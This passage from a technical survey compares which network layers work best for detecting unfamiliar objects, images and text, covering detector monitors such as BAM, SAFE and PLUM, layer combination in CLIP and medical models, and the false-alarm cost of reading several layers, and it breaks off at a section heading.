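Most studies use the benchmark introduced with VOS, a 2022 method that retrains a detector with artificial examples of unfamiliar objects. The known objects come from PASCAL-VOC, which has 20 everyday classes, or from the driving images of BDD100K. The unknown objects come from photographs in MS-COCO and OpenImages that are supposed to contain none of the known classes.

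Every box the detector draws on an image from the first group counts as known, and every box on an image from the second counts as unknown. Known objects are the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of unknown objects that a monitor wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of the known ones.

### Which detectors have a feature vector for each object

Faster R-CNN is convenient to monitor because it processes each object separately. For each region it proposes, it cuts the matching part out of its feature maps, resizes that part to a fixed grid and passes it through two fully connected layers, FC1 and FC2. It then computes the class scores and the final box from the output of FC2. FC2 is therefore a penultimate layer like that of a classifier, except that it outputs one vector per object instead of one per image.

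YOLOv8 has no such stage and applies convolutions to whole feature maps all the way to its output. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (*FindMeIfYouCan*, 2025) found that it has no final fully connected layer and no hidden features they could link directly to a single detection. They tested monitors of penultimate features on Faster R-CNN and on RT-DETR, a transformer detector, but on YOLOv8 they tested only monitors of the class scores.

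*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the activations that generate each box as its feature vector, which lets feature-based monitors run on YOLOv10. With PASCAL-VOC as the known data and OpenImages as the unknown data, a nearest-neighbour monitor accepted 54% of the unknown objects as known, compared with 72% for softmax confidence. A monitor can also crop a feature map to the predicted box, which works at any layer that keeps a spatial grid.

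### An early monitor that judged the whole image

In *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Křetínskỳ and colleagues (2022) judged the whole image rather than each detected object. They adapted their Gaussian monitor for classifiers to PolyYolo, a smaller variant of YOLO, and monitored its last two hidden layers (a batch normalisation layer and the leaky ReLU after it) because late layers had worked best in their classifiers.

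The original monitor stored each neuron's normal range for each class, which makes little sense for a street scene. A picture of a car and a pedestrian would contribute to the ranges of both classes, but the pedestrian affects only a few neurons, and which ones depends on where the pedestrian stands. The ranges for "pedestrian" would mostly describe roads and buildings. Hashemi and colleagues therefore stored a single range for each neuron across all classes, about two standard deviations either side of the neuron's mean.

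They computed these ranges from 500 images of Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The suspicion score is the share of neurons outside their range. They used a calibration set of 100 more Cityscapes images to turn this score into a p-value. They set the alarm threshold at 5% and tested 100 images of each kind.

| Test images | Flagged, leaky ReLU | Flagged, batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Cityscapes | 3 | 6 |
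| Gaussian noise, variance 0.02 | 7 | 9 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.04 | 91 | 92 |
| Black and white specks | 100 | 100 |
| Weakest adversarial attack | 65 | 61 |
| Stronger adversarial attack | 92 | 89 |
| KITTI | 100 | 100 |
| A2D2 | 100 | 100 |

The two layers gave similar results, as expected, since one is a simple function of the other. Monitoring either layer failed to flag nearly all the images with the weakest Gaussian noise, even though this noise made PolyYolo overlook many objects.

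KITTI, like Cityscapes, shows German streets filmed from a car, and the two datasets share many kinds of object. The monitor must therefore have achieved its perfect result on KITTI by reacting to something other than unknown objects, such as the camera or the way the images were processed. This casts doubt on whether it can detect unknown classes. Hashemi and colleagues suggested monitoring intermediate layers next, especially the connections that carry earlier feature maps to PolyYolo's neck.

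### Box abstractions at the penultimate layer

In *BAM*, Wu, He and colleagues (2024) returned to judging each object. They apply box abstractions to the 1,024 activations that Faster R-CNN's FC2 layer produces for each detection. They chose FC2 because layers near the output represent an object at a higher level, which is also why the designers of many classifier monitors chose such layers.

Like the original box monitor for classifiers, BAM clusters each class's training vectors and stores a box for every cluster. It then widens the boxes until they accept 95% of known objects. Large classes can need thousands of boxes, such as the 7,000 needed for cars in BDD100K.

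BAM accepted fewer unknown objects than VOS in 16 of 18 comparisons. With KITTI as the known data and a ResNet-50 backbone, BAM accepted 3.7% of the unknown objects from MS-COCO, while VOS accepted 16.0%.

Wu and colleagues also tried FC1 on KITTI with two backbones. FC2 had the lower FPR95 in four of the six comparisons, although they describe it as the weaker layer. The two largest differences also favoured FC2, for example 1.6% against 3.4% on OpenImages with the ResNet-50, and the rest were below one percentage point. This is modest evidence for FC2 over FC1, and it doesn't cover backbone layers.

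### Choosing backbone layers by their structure

Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *SAFE*, looked for layers that keep unfamiliar objects distinct from familiar ones. They call a layer sensitive if a difference between two inputs x and x* always produces a large enough difference in its features f:

‖f(x) − f(x*)‖ ≥ L · ‖x − x*‖,

for some constant L above zero. The toy network that ignored stripes would fail this test, because a horse and a zebra of the same shape gave identical features. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, help to keep a network sensitive.

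Wilson and colleagues also wanted layers followed by batch normalisation. This step subtracts a channel's training mean and divides by its training standard deviation before applying a learned scale and shift. If a channel had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, a value of 8 from an unfamiliar object is normalised to 6, far above the usual values. Previous experiments on classifiers had found such abnormally high activations for unfamiliar images.

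A ResNet-50 has four layers that meet both conditions, one at the start of each stage, and SAFE reads all four. The network's design determines their positions, so Wilson and colleagues didn't need examples of unknown objects to choose them. For each detection, SAFE crops the four feature maps to the predicted box, reduces each channel to one number and joins the results into a vector of 3,840 numbers. A small network converts this vector into a suspicion score.

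That small network needs abnormal examples to learn from. Wilson and colleagues create them by slightly altering every pixel of the training images with FGSM, the adversarial attack also used to set the weights of the 2018 Mahalanobis ensemble. They extract features from the clean and altered versions using the same boxes, then train the network to tell the two apart. This approach assumes that a real unknown object will disturb the features in a similar way, an assumption that held for some networks in the 2018 experiments and failed badly for others.

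SAFE's results were also uneven. With PASCAL-VOC as the known data and a ResNet-50 backbone, it accepted 20.1% of the unknown objects from OpenImages, compared with 51.3% for VOS and 55.7% for a nearest-neighbour monitor at the penultimate layer. On MS-COCO, its FPR95 was 47.4%, almost the same as VOS's 47.5%, and its AUROC was 0.803, lower than the nearest-neighbour monitor's 0.861.

Wilson and colleagues then trained the same kind of monitor on other sets of layers:

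| Layers read | AUROC, OpenImages | AUROC, MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 random layer | 0.753 | 0.681 |
| 4 random layers | 0.688 | 0.652 |
| 8 random layers | 0.718 | 0.654 |
| 16 random layers | 0.730 | 0.673 |
| The 12 other residual connections | 0.913 | 0.819 |
| All 60 layers | 0.899 | 0.813 |
| SAFE's four layers | 0.923 | 0.803 |

The choice of layers mattered far more than the number. Sixteen random layers did worse than one, perhaps because the poor layers masked useful information from the good ones. But the 12 other residual connections did almost as well as SAFE's four on OpenImages and slightly better on MS-COCO. Both differences are within the standard deviation across SAFE's training runs (0.010 on OpenImages and 0.024 on MS-COCO). The comparison therefore supports using residual connections but gives little reason to prefer the four with their own batch normalisation. Four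 layers are still more practical than twelve because they give the small network a much shorter input.

Wilson and colleagues also tested the convolutional layers one at a time. The four layers that SAFE uses were among the best, although a cluster of others did fairly well. Wilson and colleagues cite this result to defend their choice of layers, but they don't discuss how much the four together improve on the best one alone.

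### The task boundary

PLUM, the monitor that Lee, Park and Kang introduced in November 2026, reads a single layer. They chose it by asking where representing unknown objects stops being useful to a detector. They define the task boundary as the point where the layers built only for the known classes begin. In Faster R-CNN, this is just before the neck, a feature pyramid. In Deformable DETR, it is just before the transformer that processes the backbone features.

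Layers beyond the boundary are trained only to find and separate the known classes, so they can discard what distinguishes a zebra from a horse. A monitor should therefore read features from before the boundary, but not from the early layers, which describe local patterns rather than whole objects. Lee and colleagues conclude that the last backbone stage, called res5 in a ResNet-50, is the best choice.

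PLUM crops the res5 feature map to each detected box, averages each of its 2,048 channels and scales the resulting vector to length 1. It then computes the same kind of Mahalanobis score as the classifier monitors, where a low score is suspicious. PLUM estimates the class means and shared covariance from the detector's own boxes on training images, grouped by predicted class. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features is hard to estimate reliably, so PLUM shrinks the estimate towards a multiple of the identity matrix. The method doesn't require examples of unknown objects or training a second network.

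### Comparing boxes of similar size

A small box usually produces different features from a large one, even if both contain cars. Lee and colleagues use a simple example to show the problem this can cause. In their example, known objects have an average distance of 10 from their class mean in small boxes and 0 in large ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Unknown objects lie 2 units farther out in both cases. Half of the known objects and half of the unknown objects are in small boxes.

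A single distance threshold must be set at 11.28 to accept 95% of known objects. It catches most unknown objects in small boxes, where their average distance is 12, but almost none in large boxes, where their average is 2. It also rejects 10% of the known objects in small boxes. Comparing each box only with boxes of the same size raises the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.92 without changing the features.

PLUM sorts boxes into eight groups by size (four levels) and by whether they touch the image's edge. An object at the edge is often incomplete, which also changes its features. Within each group, PLUM removes any remaining linear trend between the score and the logarithm of the box's area. It then ranks the corrected score among those of reference boxes from the same group, which gives a p-value like the one from a calibration set. The giraffe that the detector classified as a horse had a p-value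 of 0.002, while a real horse had 0.92. If the alarm is set to sound at 0.05 or below, at most 5% of known objects in each group should trigger it, provided the reference boxes are statistically like the new ones.

This condition may not hold exactly, because PLUM takes its reference boxes from images on which the detector was trained. In practice, the groups' false-alarm rates ranged from 0.8% to 7.5% on PASCAL-VOC and from 2.6% to 5.8% on BDD100K. With a single threshold, they ranged from nearly zero to 20.1% on PASCAL-VOC and from nearly zero to 36.6% on BDD100K.

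### Results layer by layer

Lee and colleagues applied PLUM's distance at every main stage of the two detectors. The table gives the AUROC averaged over MS-COCO and OpenImages, with and without ranking among similar boxes.

| Layer | PASCAL-VOC, no ranking | PASCAL-VOC, ranked | BDD100K, no ranking | BDD100K, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Faster R-CNN** | | | | |
| Backbone stage 1 (res2) | 0.725 | 0.868 | 0.535 | 0.896 |
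| Backbone stage 2 (res3) | 0.669 | 0.884 | 0.518 | 0.923 |
| Backbone stage 3 (res4) | 0.635 | 0.897 | 0.782 | 0.949 |
| Last backbone stage (res5) | 0.742 | 0.930 | 0.944 | 0.963 |
| Feature pyramid | 0.539 | 0.823 | not tested | not tested |
| FC1 | 0.547 | 0.602 | 0.844 | 0.882 |
| FC2 | 0.585 | 0.650 | 0.878 | 0.866 |
| Class scores | 0.780 | 0.769 | 0.868 | 0.841 |
| **Deformable DETR** | | | | |
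| Last backbone stage | 0.804 | 0.929 | 0.958 | 0.944 |
| Transformer decoder | 0.576 | 0.488 | 0.943 | 0.876 |

With ranking, the AUROC rises steadily through the Faster R-CNN backbone and drops after the task boundary. The drop is large on PASCAL-VOC, from 0.930 at res5 to 0.650 at FC2, the layer BAM uses. In Deformable DETR, the decoder does no better than chance on the same data.

The effects of layer choice and ranking depend on each other. On PASCAL-VOC, computing the unranked distance at res5 instead of FC2 adds 0.157 to the AUROC, and ranking at FC2 adds 0.065, but doing both adds 0.345. Without ranking, the class scores would look like a better choice than res5, so a researcher who compared layers with one threshold for all boxes could easily have picked the wrong layer.

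Ranking made Deformable DETR's results slightly worse on BDD100K. Only 2.7% of the known boxes there touched the edge of the image, against about a third of the unknown ones. Using a single threshold had in effect made contact with the edge a sign of an unknown object, and ranking removed that advantage. The advantage probably would not exist on a real road.

These results are strong evidence about where a Mahalanobis distance works best, but they don't prove that FC2 has lost the information. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a trained classifier might still find it there. Wilson and colleagues ran a nearest-neighbour monitor at the penultimate layer without any ranking, and it had an AUROC of about 0.85 on PASCAL-VOC, compared with 0.585 for the Mahalanobis distance at FC2. Nobody has compared the two layers using nearest neighbours and ranking at both.

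Part of FC2's weakness may come from its sensitivity to the position of the box. When Lee and colleagues shifted the boxes slightly at random, two scores at FC2, one of them a Mahalanobis distance, lost between 0.08 and 0.16 of AUROC. A nearest-neighbour score lost at most 0.055, and PLUM lost at most 0.006. Fully connected layers respond to where an object sits inside its box, whereas PLUM's averaging discards that information.

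Pretraining could also explain the backbone's success. Detector backbones usually start from weights trained on ImageNet, as BAM's did, and ImageNet's classes include zebras and pizzas. If PLUM's detectors started the same way, their backbones had learned to recognise some of the "unknown" objects before learning the known classes, while the later layers had not. The task boundary would then be where the pretrained layers end, and the advantage of res5 might shrink in a detector trained from scratch.

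### One layer against four

Lee and colleagues also ran SAFE on their Faster R-CNN detections, using its published network:

| Known and unknown data | SAFE, four layers: AUROC | PLUM, one layer: AUROC | SAFE: FPR95 | PLUM: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC, MS-COCO | 0.786 | 0.915 | 51.1% | 44.2% |
| PASCAL-VOC, OpenImages | 0.907 | 0.945 | 24.0% | 29.3% |
| BDD100K, MS-COCO | 0.920 | 0.951 | 23.9% | 24.4% |
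| BDD100K, OpenImages | 0.953 | 0.975 | 14.0% | 13.9% |

PLUM had the higher AUROC in all four cases, but at the threshold that accepts 95% of known objects, SAFE accepted fewer unknown ones in two of them. With Deformable DETR, PLUM did better on both measures except on PASCAL-VOC with OpenImages, where SAFE had an AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.951 for PLUM.

This comparison can't show that one layer is better than four, because the monitors also differ in their scores, their training and their use of box size. The ranking accounts for much of PLUM's lead. Without it, the res5 distance averages 0.742 on PASCAL-VOC, well below SAFE's average of 0.847. Ranking works with any score, so an engineer could add it to SAFE, but Lee and colleagues didn't test this combination or apply PLUM's distance to several backbone stages together. The only other multi-layer method in their comparison, Gram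 matrices, did worse than both monitors except on PASCAL-VOC with MS-COCO, where its AUROC was slightly higher than SAFE's.

### Unknown objects or unfamiliar photographs?

Known and unknown objects in the benchmark come from different datasets, with different cameras, scenes and image processing. A monitor could separate them using these differences instead of features of the objects, much as the PolyYolo monitor flagged every KITTI image. This shortcut would not work on a real car, where the same camera records both known and unknown objects.

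Lee and colleagues tested whether the results depended on known and unknown objects coming from different datasets. They replaced the known objects from PASCAL-VOC with objects of the same classes from MS-COCO, the source of the unknown objects. PLUM's AUROC changed by only 0.006, but SAFE's fell by 0.284. SAFE's AUROC on the ordinary benchmark was 0.786, so a fall of that size would leave it close to chance.

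Another test used boxes placed on empty background, where a monitor should find no difference between the two datasets and its AUROC should therefore be 0.5. SAFE's AUROC differed from 0.5 by 0.21 to 0.44, so it could often separate the datasets without an object in the box. PLUM's AUROC was within 0.06 of 0.5 in three cases but reached 0.735 on PASCAL-VOC with OpenImages.

The layer results for PASCAL-VOC and OpenImages differ from those for the other dataset pairs. With OpenImages as the unknown data, even the first backbone stage reached a ranked AUROC of 0.933, close to the 0.945 of res5. With MS-COCO, the first stage reached only 0.804, compared with 0.915 for res5. If PASCAL-VOC and OpenImages differ in fine detail or colour, early layers could detect the difference easily, which would explain their good results and PLUM's reaction to empty background.

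SAFE's early layers and its training are equally plausible causes of its failure. The small network learned to detect faint pixel noise on otherwise identical objects, a task that depends on low-level differences and not on what the object is. Training the same network on res5 alone, then repeating the test with a shared source, would help to separate the two explanations.

### Wrong labels and missing boxes

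Some objects in the benchmark also have the wrong label. In their 2025 study, Wu and colleagues searched the 1,852 OpenImages pictures with a detector that recognises more than 500 classes and found known objects in 104 of them. These made up about 13% of all the objects their detectors found there. The errors raised FPR95 by 9.9 percentage points with PASCAL-VOC as the known data and by 5.6 points with BDD100K.

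Such errors favour monitors that react to image style. Suppose 13% of the boxes in the unknown set contain cars, a class the detector knows. A monitor that judges objects correctly would accept about 95% of these cars, and the benchmark would count each one as a mistake, adding about 12 points to FPR95. A monitor that rejects anything from an unfamiliar camera would reject the cars too, and the benchmark would count those rejections as correct.

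The opposite error occurs in the known data. Wu and colleagues estimate that 16.5% of the BDD100K test images and 8.7% of the PASCAL-VOC test images contain an object of an unknown class. If the detector gives such an object a known label and the monitor rejects it, the benchmark counts a false alarm. Accepting 95% of the supposedly known objects therefore requires a looser threshold, which also lets the monitor accept more objects from the unknown set.

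Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images by hand. Many of these images showed people, or dining tables on which only the food and cutlery were labeled. They then sorted the remaining unknown objects for PASCAL-VOC into near ones, such as foxes and zebras, and far ones. They call the unknown objects for BDD100K "farther" because everyday photographs have little in common with driving scenes.

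Montoya and colleagues counted the unknown objects that the detector never boxed, which AUROC and FPR95 leave out. In the original benchmark, the BDD100K version of Faster R-CNN drew no boxes on 59% of the OpenImages pictures. Across the detectors and monitors they tested, only about 14% of near unknown objects were both boxed and recognised as unknown. For farther objects, the share was about 3% with monitors that used class scores and about 9% with monitors that used penultimate or intermediate features. Using hidden layers therefore helped, but most unknown objects never reached the monitor. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold would pass more of them to the monitor, along with more boxes that contain nothing of interest.

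## Is the choice different for large pretrained transformers?

In tests of CLIP, a widely used pretrained model, the final layer was usually the best single layer for detecting unfamiliar photographs. Averaging its score with those from a few earlier layers often worked much better. On medical images and text, an earlier layer often beat the final one.

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, represents each patch as a vector and updates these vectors in a series of blocks. The blocks have residual connections, as in a ResNet, so the final features are the first features plus everything the blocks added. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) found that these connections matter even more in vision transformers than in ResNets, and that the early and late layers of vision transformers are more alike. Early information can still disappear, because a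 later block can add a vector that cancels it.

All blocks also produce vectors of the same length, unlike the stages of a ResNet-50, so the model's own output layer can process the features of any block.

Many of these models were trained on pairs of images and captions instead of a fixed set of classes. CLIP turns images and text into vectors and is trained to make the vectors of matching pairs similar. To use it as a classifier, an engineer writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose phrase vector is closest to the image vector.

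### Reading every layer through the same projection

A common suspicion score for CLIP is maximum concept matching (MCM). If v is the image vector and t_c the text vector for class c, the score is

s = max_c exp(cos(v, t_c)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(v, t_j)/τ),

and a low value is suspicious. The temperature τ controls how sharply the score reacts to differences. Cosines of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 give a score of 0.36 with τ = 1, but more than 0.999 with τ = 0.01.

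*Mysteries of the Deep* applied this score to intermediate layers of CLIP by passing their features through the projection that normally follows the last layer. It also tested six other kinds of model, using the highest class probability for those with a fixed classifier. The familiar images came from ImageNet, and the unfamiliar ones from iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures.

Most models did best at or near the final layer. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, a 12-layer transformer, AUROC rose consistently with depth. There were a few exceptions, such as a lower FPR95 at layer 3 of DINOv2, a model trained without labels. Using a single intermediate layer brought small and inconsistent gains at best.

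This differs from the convolutional detectors, in which a single earlier layer often beat the last backbone layer. Part of the difference may come from how the monitors use the layers. In the laser-scan studies, Yatbaz and colleagues trained a separate monitor for each layer or combination. Here, every CLIP layer passes through a projection trained only for the last one, which may fail to extract useful information from early layers. The tasks also differ, since finding a missed object depends more on fine spatial detail than recognising an unfamiliar photograph does.

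### Choosing layers from familiar images alone

To combine layers, *Mysteries of the Deep* averages their MCM scores, always including the final layer. With 12 layers and at most five in a combination, there are 562 candidates. The selection rule needs only unlabelled familiar images. For each candidate, it computes the average score of every image, sorts these averages into the bins of a histogram and calculates the entropy

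H = −Σ_b p_b log p_b,

where p_b is the share of images in bin b. It then keeps the candidate with the lowest entropy. If one candidate spreads the images evenly over four bins, its entropy is 1.39. If another puts 85% in one bin and 5% in each of the others, its entropy is 0.59, so the rule prefers the second.

The rule is based on the idea that unfamiliar images will stand out more clearly if familiar ones have similar scores, but it does not use the scores of unfamiliar images. A layer that gave every image the same score would have zero entropy but could not distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

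Across combinations of CLIP layers, lower entropy tended to go with lower FPR95 on ImageNet. The rule beat five other ways of choosing or averaging layers, including averaging all layers. Random combinations performed about as well on average but varied widely, so the rule may help mainly by avoiding bad combinations.

### Where combining layers helped

The table gives FPR95, here the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted, with ImageNet as the familiar data. Each cell gives the result for the final layer, then the result for the chosen combination.

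| CLIP network | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 33.9% → 12.0% | 41.0% → 29.0% | 46.7% → 35.7% | 60.9% → 39.4% | 45.6% → 29.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 30.7% → 16.0% | 37.4% → 45.6% | 43.7% → 35.7% | 57.3% → 25.5% | 42.3% → 30.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 24.9% → 25.2% | 29.6% → 29.2% | 35.5% → 35.0% | 58.7% → 59.0% | 37.2% → 37.1% |
| ResNet-50x4 | 44.0% → 41.8% | 35.1% → 31.8% | 44.3% → 40.5% | 57.2% → 52.4% | 45.2% → 41.6% |

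The ViT-B/16 result is stronger evidence than most comparisons with a last layer, because the last layer was also the best single layer by AUROC with this score. Combining layers cut the average by nearly 12 percentage points but worsened detection of SUN scenes.

The combination also improved detection of near-OOD images, which it does not do in many convolutional classifiers. AUROC rose from 0.735 to 0.810 on NINCO and from 0.627 to 0.704 on SSB-Hard, another dataset whose classes closely resemble ImageNet's.

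With PASCAL-VOC as the familiar data, the gains depended on the network. For ViT-B/16, the average FPR95 fell from 40.2% to 27.0%, but an existing method that adjusts CLIP's weights and examines local patches did slightly better, at 26.7%. For ViT-B/32, the average barely changed, and on Places FPR95 rose from 37.7% to 49.2%. The gains also depended on the score. On ImageNet, combining layers lowered the AUROC of ViT-B/32 from 0.832 to 0.823 when the highest raw similarity replaced MCM.

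Outside CLIP, combining layers made very little difference for transformers trained on labelled classes. It moderately improved results for MAE and MoCo v3, which learned from images without labels. SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder learned from images and text, as CLIP did, but SigLIP 2's gains were unreliable and Perception Encoder got worse when many layers were combined. Training on image-text pairs is therefore not enough to make combining layers work.

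### Why an average can beat its best layer

*Mysteries of the Deep* attributes CLIP's gains to layers that represent images differently but often agree on the most likely class. Averaging scores across layers can't make the gap between the mean scores of familiar and unfamiliar images larger than it is at the best layer, because the gap for the average score is the average of the layers' gaps. The paper's proof that averaging does this is therefore wrong.

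Averaging can still help by reducing random variation. Suppose the gap is 1.0 at one layer and 0.8 at another, and the scores at each layer have a standard deviation of 1. The averaged scores have a gap of 0.9. If the scores at the two layers vary independently, the standard deviation of their average is 0.71, so the gap is 1.27 standard deviations, larger than at either layer. If their correlation is 0.9, the standard deviation falls only to 0.97, and the gap is 0.92 standard deviations, smaller than at the first layer. This fits the small gains in transformers trained on labelled classes, whose layers were more redundant.

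### Medical images

The final layer is a less reliable choice for medical images. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (Rai, Di Salvo et al., 2026) applied MCM to every layer of UniMedCLIP, a CLIP-style model for medicine. Early layers worked best for tissue slides, which differ mainly in texture, and middle layers worked best for brain MRI.

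They also found that the entropy rule is sensitive to the number of histogram bins. On brain scans, changing this number altered AUROC by up to 19.3 percentage points. Their version calculates the entropy with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins and averages the five values. The table compares the AUROC of this version, the original 16-bin rule and the final layer on two medical models.

| Model and test | Final layer | One histogram | Five histograms |
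|---|---|---|---|
| UniMedCLIP, tissue, near | 0.505 | 0.291 | 0.546 |
| UniMedCLIP, tissue, far | 0.843 | 0.971 | 0.974 |
| UniMedCLIP, brain, near | 0.552 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| UniMedCLIP, brain, far | 0.086 | 0.977 | 0.992 |
| BioMedCLIP, tissue, near | 0.527 | 0.321 | 0.364 |
| BioMedCLIP, tissue, far | 0.463 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| BioMedCLIP, brain, near | 0.904 | 0.500 | 0.973 |
| BioMedCLIP, brain, far | 0.490 | 0.607 | 1.000 |

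The brain results look excellent, but their "near" test only requires the monitor to tell CT scans from MRI. The near test for tissue uses other cancer types, species and scanners, and no method did much better than chance on it. With BioMedCLIP, both versions of the rule chose layers at which the monitor scored unfamiliar slides as more familiar than familiar ones.

*CLASP* (Islam, Panambur and colleagues, 2026) examined the rule's main assumption and found only a weak link between low entropy and good detection on tissue slides. On a harder test that treated healthy brain scans as familiar and scans showing tumours as unfamiliar, the two versions of the rule had AUROCs of 0.115 and 0.152 with UniMedCLIP, while the final layer alone reached 0.389.

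CLASP starts with the final layer and ranks the others by how much new information their similarities to the text phrases provide about the image. A second test determines how many layers to keep. CLASP then records the similarity to every phrase at each chosen layer, adds a compressed version of the visual features and computes a Mahalanobis distance. Two images can have the same highest similarity but different patterns of similarity across the phrases, and MCM would not detect that difference.

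On the near tissue test with UniMedCLIP, CLASP selected layers 3, 8 and 12 and reached an AUROC of 0.875. When Islam and colleagues replaced its ranking with an entropy-based one and kept the rest of the method, it selected layers 7 and 12 and reached 0.803. Layer choice therefore mattered, but the entropy-based monitor of Rai and colleagues reached only 0.546 on this test, so much of the improvement came from better scoring. A Mahalanobis distance on visual features alone reached 0.805, and with BioMedCLIP it scored higher than CLASP (0.730 versus 0.706).

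CLASP's choice of layers is also unstable. In ten repetitions with about 80% of the familiar tissue images, it chose the same three layers only half the time. AUROC still averaged 0.867, so several combinations must work about equally well. Chest X-rays with unfamiliar findings remained difficult, and CLASP's AUROC on them was at most 0.664.

### Choosing layers for each image

A fixed combination may suit some images better than others. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe (2026), in *Not All Layers Are Equal*, introduced Voyager, which trains a small network to choose among 1,981 combinations of CLIP layers for each image. The training set contains four ImageNet images per class and 5,078 web images of things outside those classes.

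With ViT-B/16, Voyager wrongly accepted 18.9% of unfamiliar images. The best fixed combination of layers, chosen with the same web pictures and layer scores, accepted 34.6%, and the final layer accepted 45.6%. Choosing layers separately for each image therefore accounts for much of the gain over the final layer. An oracle that used the test labels to choose layers for each image accepted only 7.1%.

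Unlike the entropy rule, Voyager needs examples of unfamiliar images. These examples don't come from the test sets, but they show animals, plants and man-made objects, so some may resemble the plants and animals in iNaturalist, where Voyager did best. With ViT-B/32, Voyager's average FPR95 was 28.6%, only slightly better than the entropy rule's 29.0%.

### Unfamiliar text

Direct evidence from text classifiers shows that using several layers together can work better than using the best single layer. In *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2023) tested transformers such as BERT on more than 180 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets in four languages, and found that the last layer was rarely the best.

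As Guglielmo and Masana did with images, they measured how unusual the vector of all the layers' scores was. One of their measures, integrated rank-weighted depth, projects the vectors onto many random directions. Along each direction, it finds the share of familiar vectors on each side of the new one and takes the smaller share. This share is small for an outlier, which has few or no familiar vectors on one side. Another measure, the isolation forest, counts how many random splits it takes to separate a vector from the rest. The table gives the average AUROC.

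| Score at each layer | Last layer only | Mean of all layers | Isolation forest | Rank-weighted depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Rank-weighted depth | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The best combination, cosine similarity merged by rank-weighted depth, also beat an oracle that used the best single layer for each task. Darrin and colleagues found this combination by comparing many on the test data, so 0.99 may be somewhat optimistic. The isolation forest is the safer choice because it beat the last layer with all three scores. The unfamiliar texts also came from different datasets, so a monitor could succeed partly by recognising their style.

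### Off-topic questions and wrong answers

Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-BAM*, use box abstractions to keep a specialised language model from answering questions outside its field. LoRA, a common way to specialise a model, leaves an existing weight matrix W unchanged and adds two small trainable matrices, A and B. For an input vector v, the layer then outputs

Wv + BAv.

The monitor takes Av as input, which has only 32 numbers in the experiment. Like earlier box monitors, it stores a box for each cluster of training vectors, but it widens each side in proportion to how much the cluster varies in that direction.

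Tight boxes can reject a familiar question when a user rewords it. Wu and colleagues therefore added a training term that pulls the vectors of a question and its paraphrase together. They tested a half-billion-parameter model specialised for medical questions. The table gives the share of questions that each monitor rejected, with 100 questions for each subject other than medicine.

| Training and monitor | Reworded medical | Anatomy | Biology | Nutrition | Law | Computer science |
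|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, boxes | 9% | 22% | 34% | 39% | 55% | 54% |
| Ordinary, Mahalanobis | 6% | 24% | 52% | 35% | 81% | 97% |
| With paraphrases, boxes | 3% | 55% | 58% | 91% | 95% | 84% |
| With paraphrases, Mahalanobis | 7% | 25% | 49% | 35% | 96% | 77% |

After ordinary training, the boxes did worse than the Mahalanobis distance on every subject except nutrition, though they rejected more of the medical questions. Their success therefore depends on the additional training. The experiment doesn't compare layers, so it can't show whether the LoRA features are better than those elsewhere in the model. A medical model may also answer many anatomy questions correctly, and a monitor meant to detect errors would be wrong to reject those.

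Hidden layers may add little to signals from the output when detecting wrong answers. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the output-side signals available when a model answers, then added the model's hidden states. This raised AUROC by about 0.004 for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple-choice questions. They point out that hidden states can detect errors well by themselves and still add little to a strong output monitor.

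## What does reading more layers cost?

A monitor that reads more layers can raise more false alarms, and it needs more data to describe normal behaviour. The engineer also has to choose the layers, run extra computations and get access to the network's internals. Most of these drawbacks have a remedy, but it often makes the monitor somewhat less sensitive.

### False alarms add up

Suppose three layers each have their own monitor, any one of them can raise an alarm, and each wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 normal inputs. If all three flag the same 50 inputs, the total false-alarm rate is 5%. If no two monitors flag the same input, it is 15%. If their false alarms are independent, it is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%.

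*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* gives the chance of at least one false alarm from m independent layers as 1 − (1 − α)^m, where α is each layer's false-alarm rate. With 17 layers at 5% each, that is 58%. Calibrating each monitor separately doesn't control this combined rate. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) calibrates three anomaly detectors at 5% each and states that this gives no guarantee for the three together.

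The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of monitors. With three layers and a 5% limit, each monitor may flag only 1.67% of normal inputs. This keeps the total within 5%, however the layers depend on each other.

This makes each monitor less sensitive. Suppose normal scores are Gaussian and independent, and an anomaly raises the score at one of three layers by two standard deviations without affecting the other two. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a monitor on the right layer alone would catch 64% of such anomalies. The three corrected monitors together would catch 47%. But a monitor on either of the other layers alone would catch only 5%, so the correction can still be worthwhile if the engineer doesn't know which layer will respond.

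The correction also requires more calibration data. A single monitor with a 5% threshold needs at least 19 calibration inputs before any p-value can be low enough to trigger an alarm, while a Bonferroni correction across 17 layers needs at least 339.

### Calibrating one combined score

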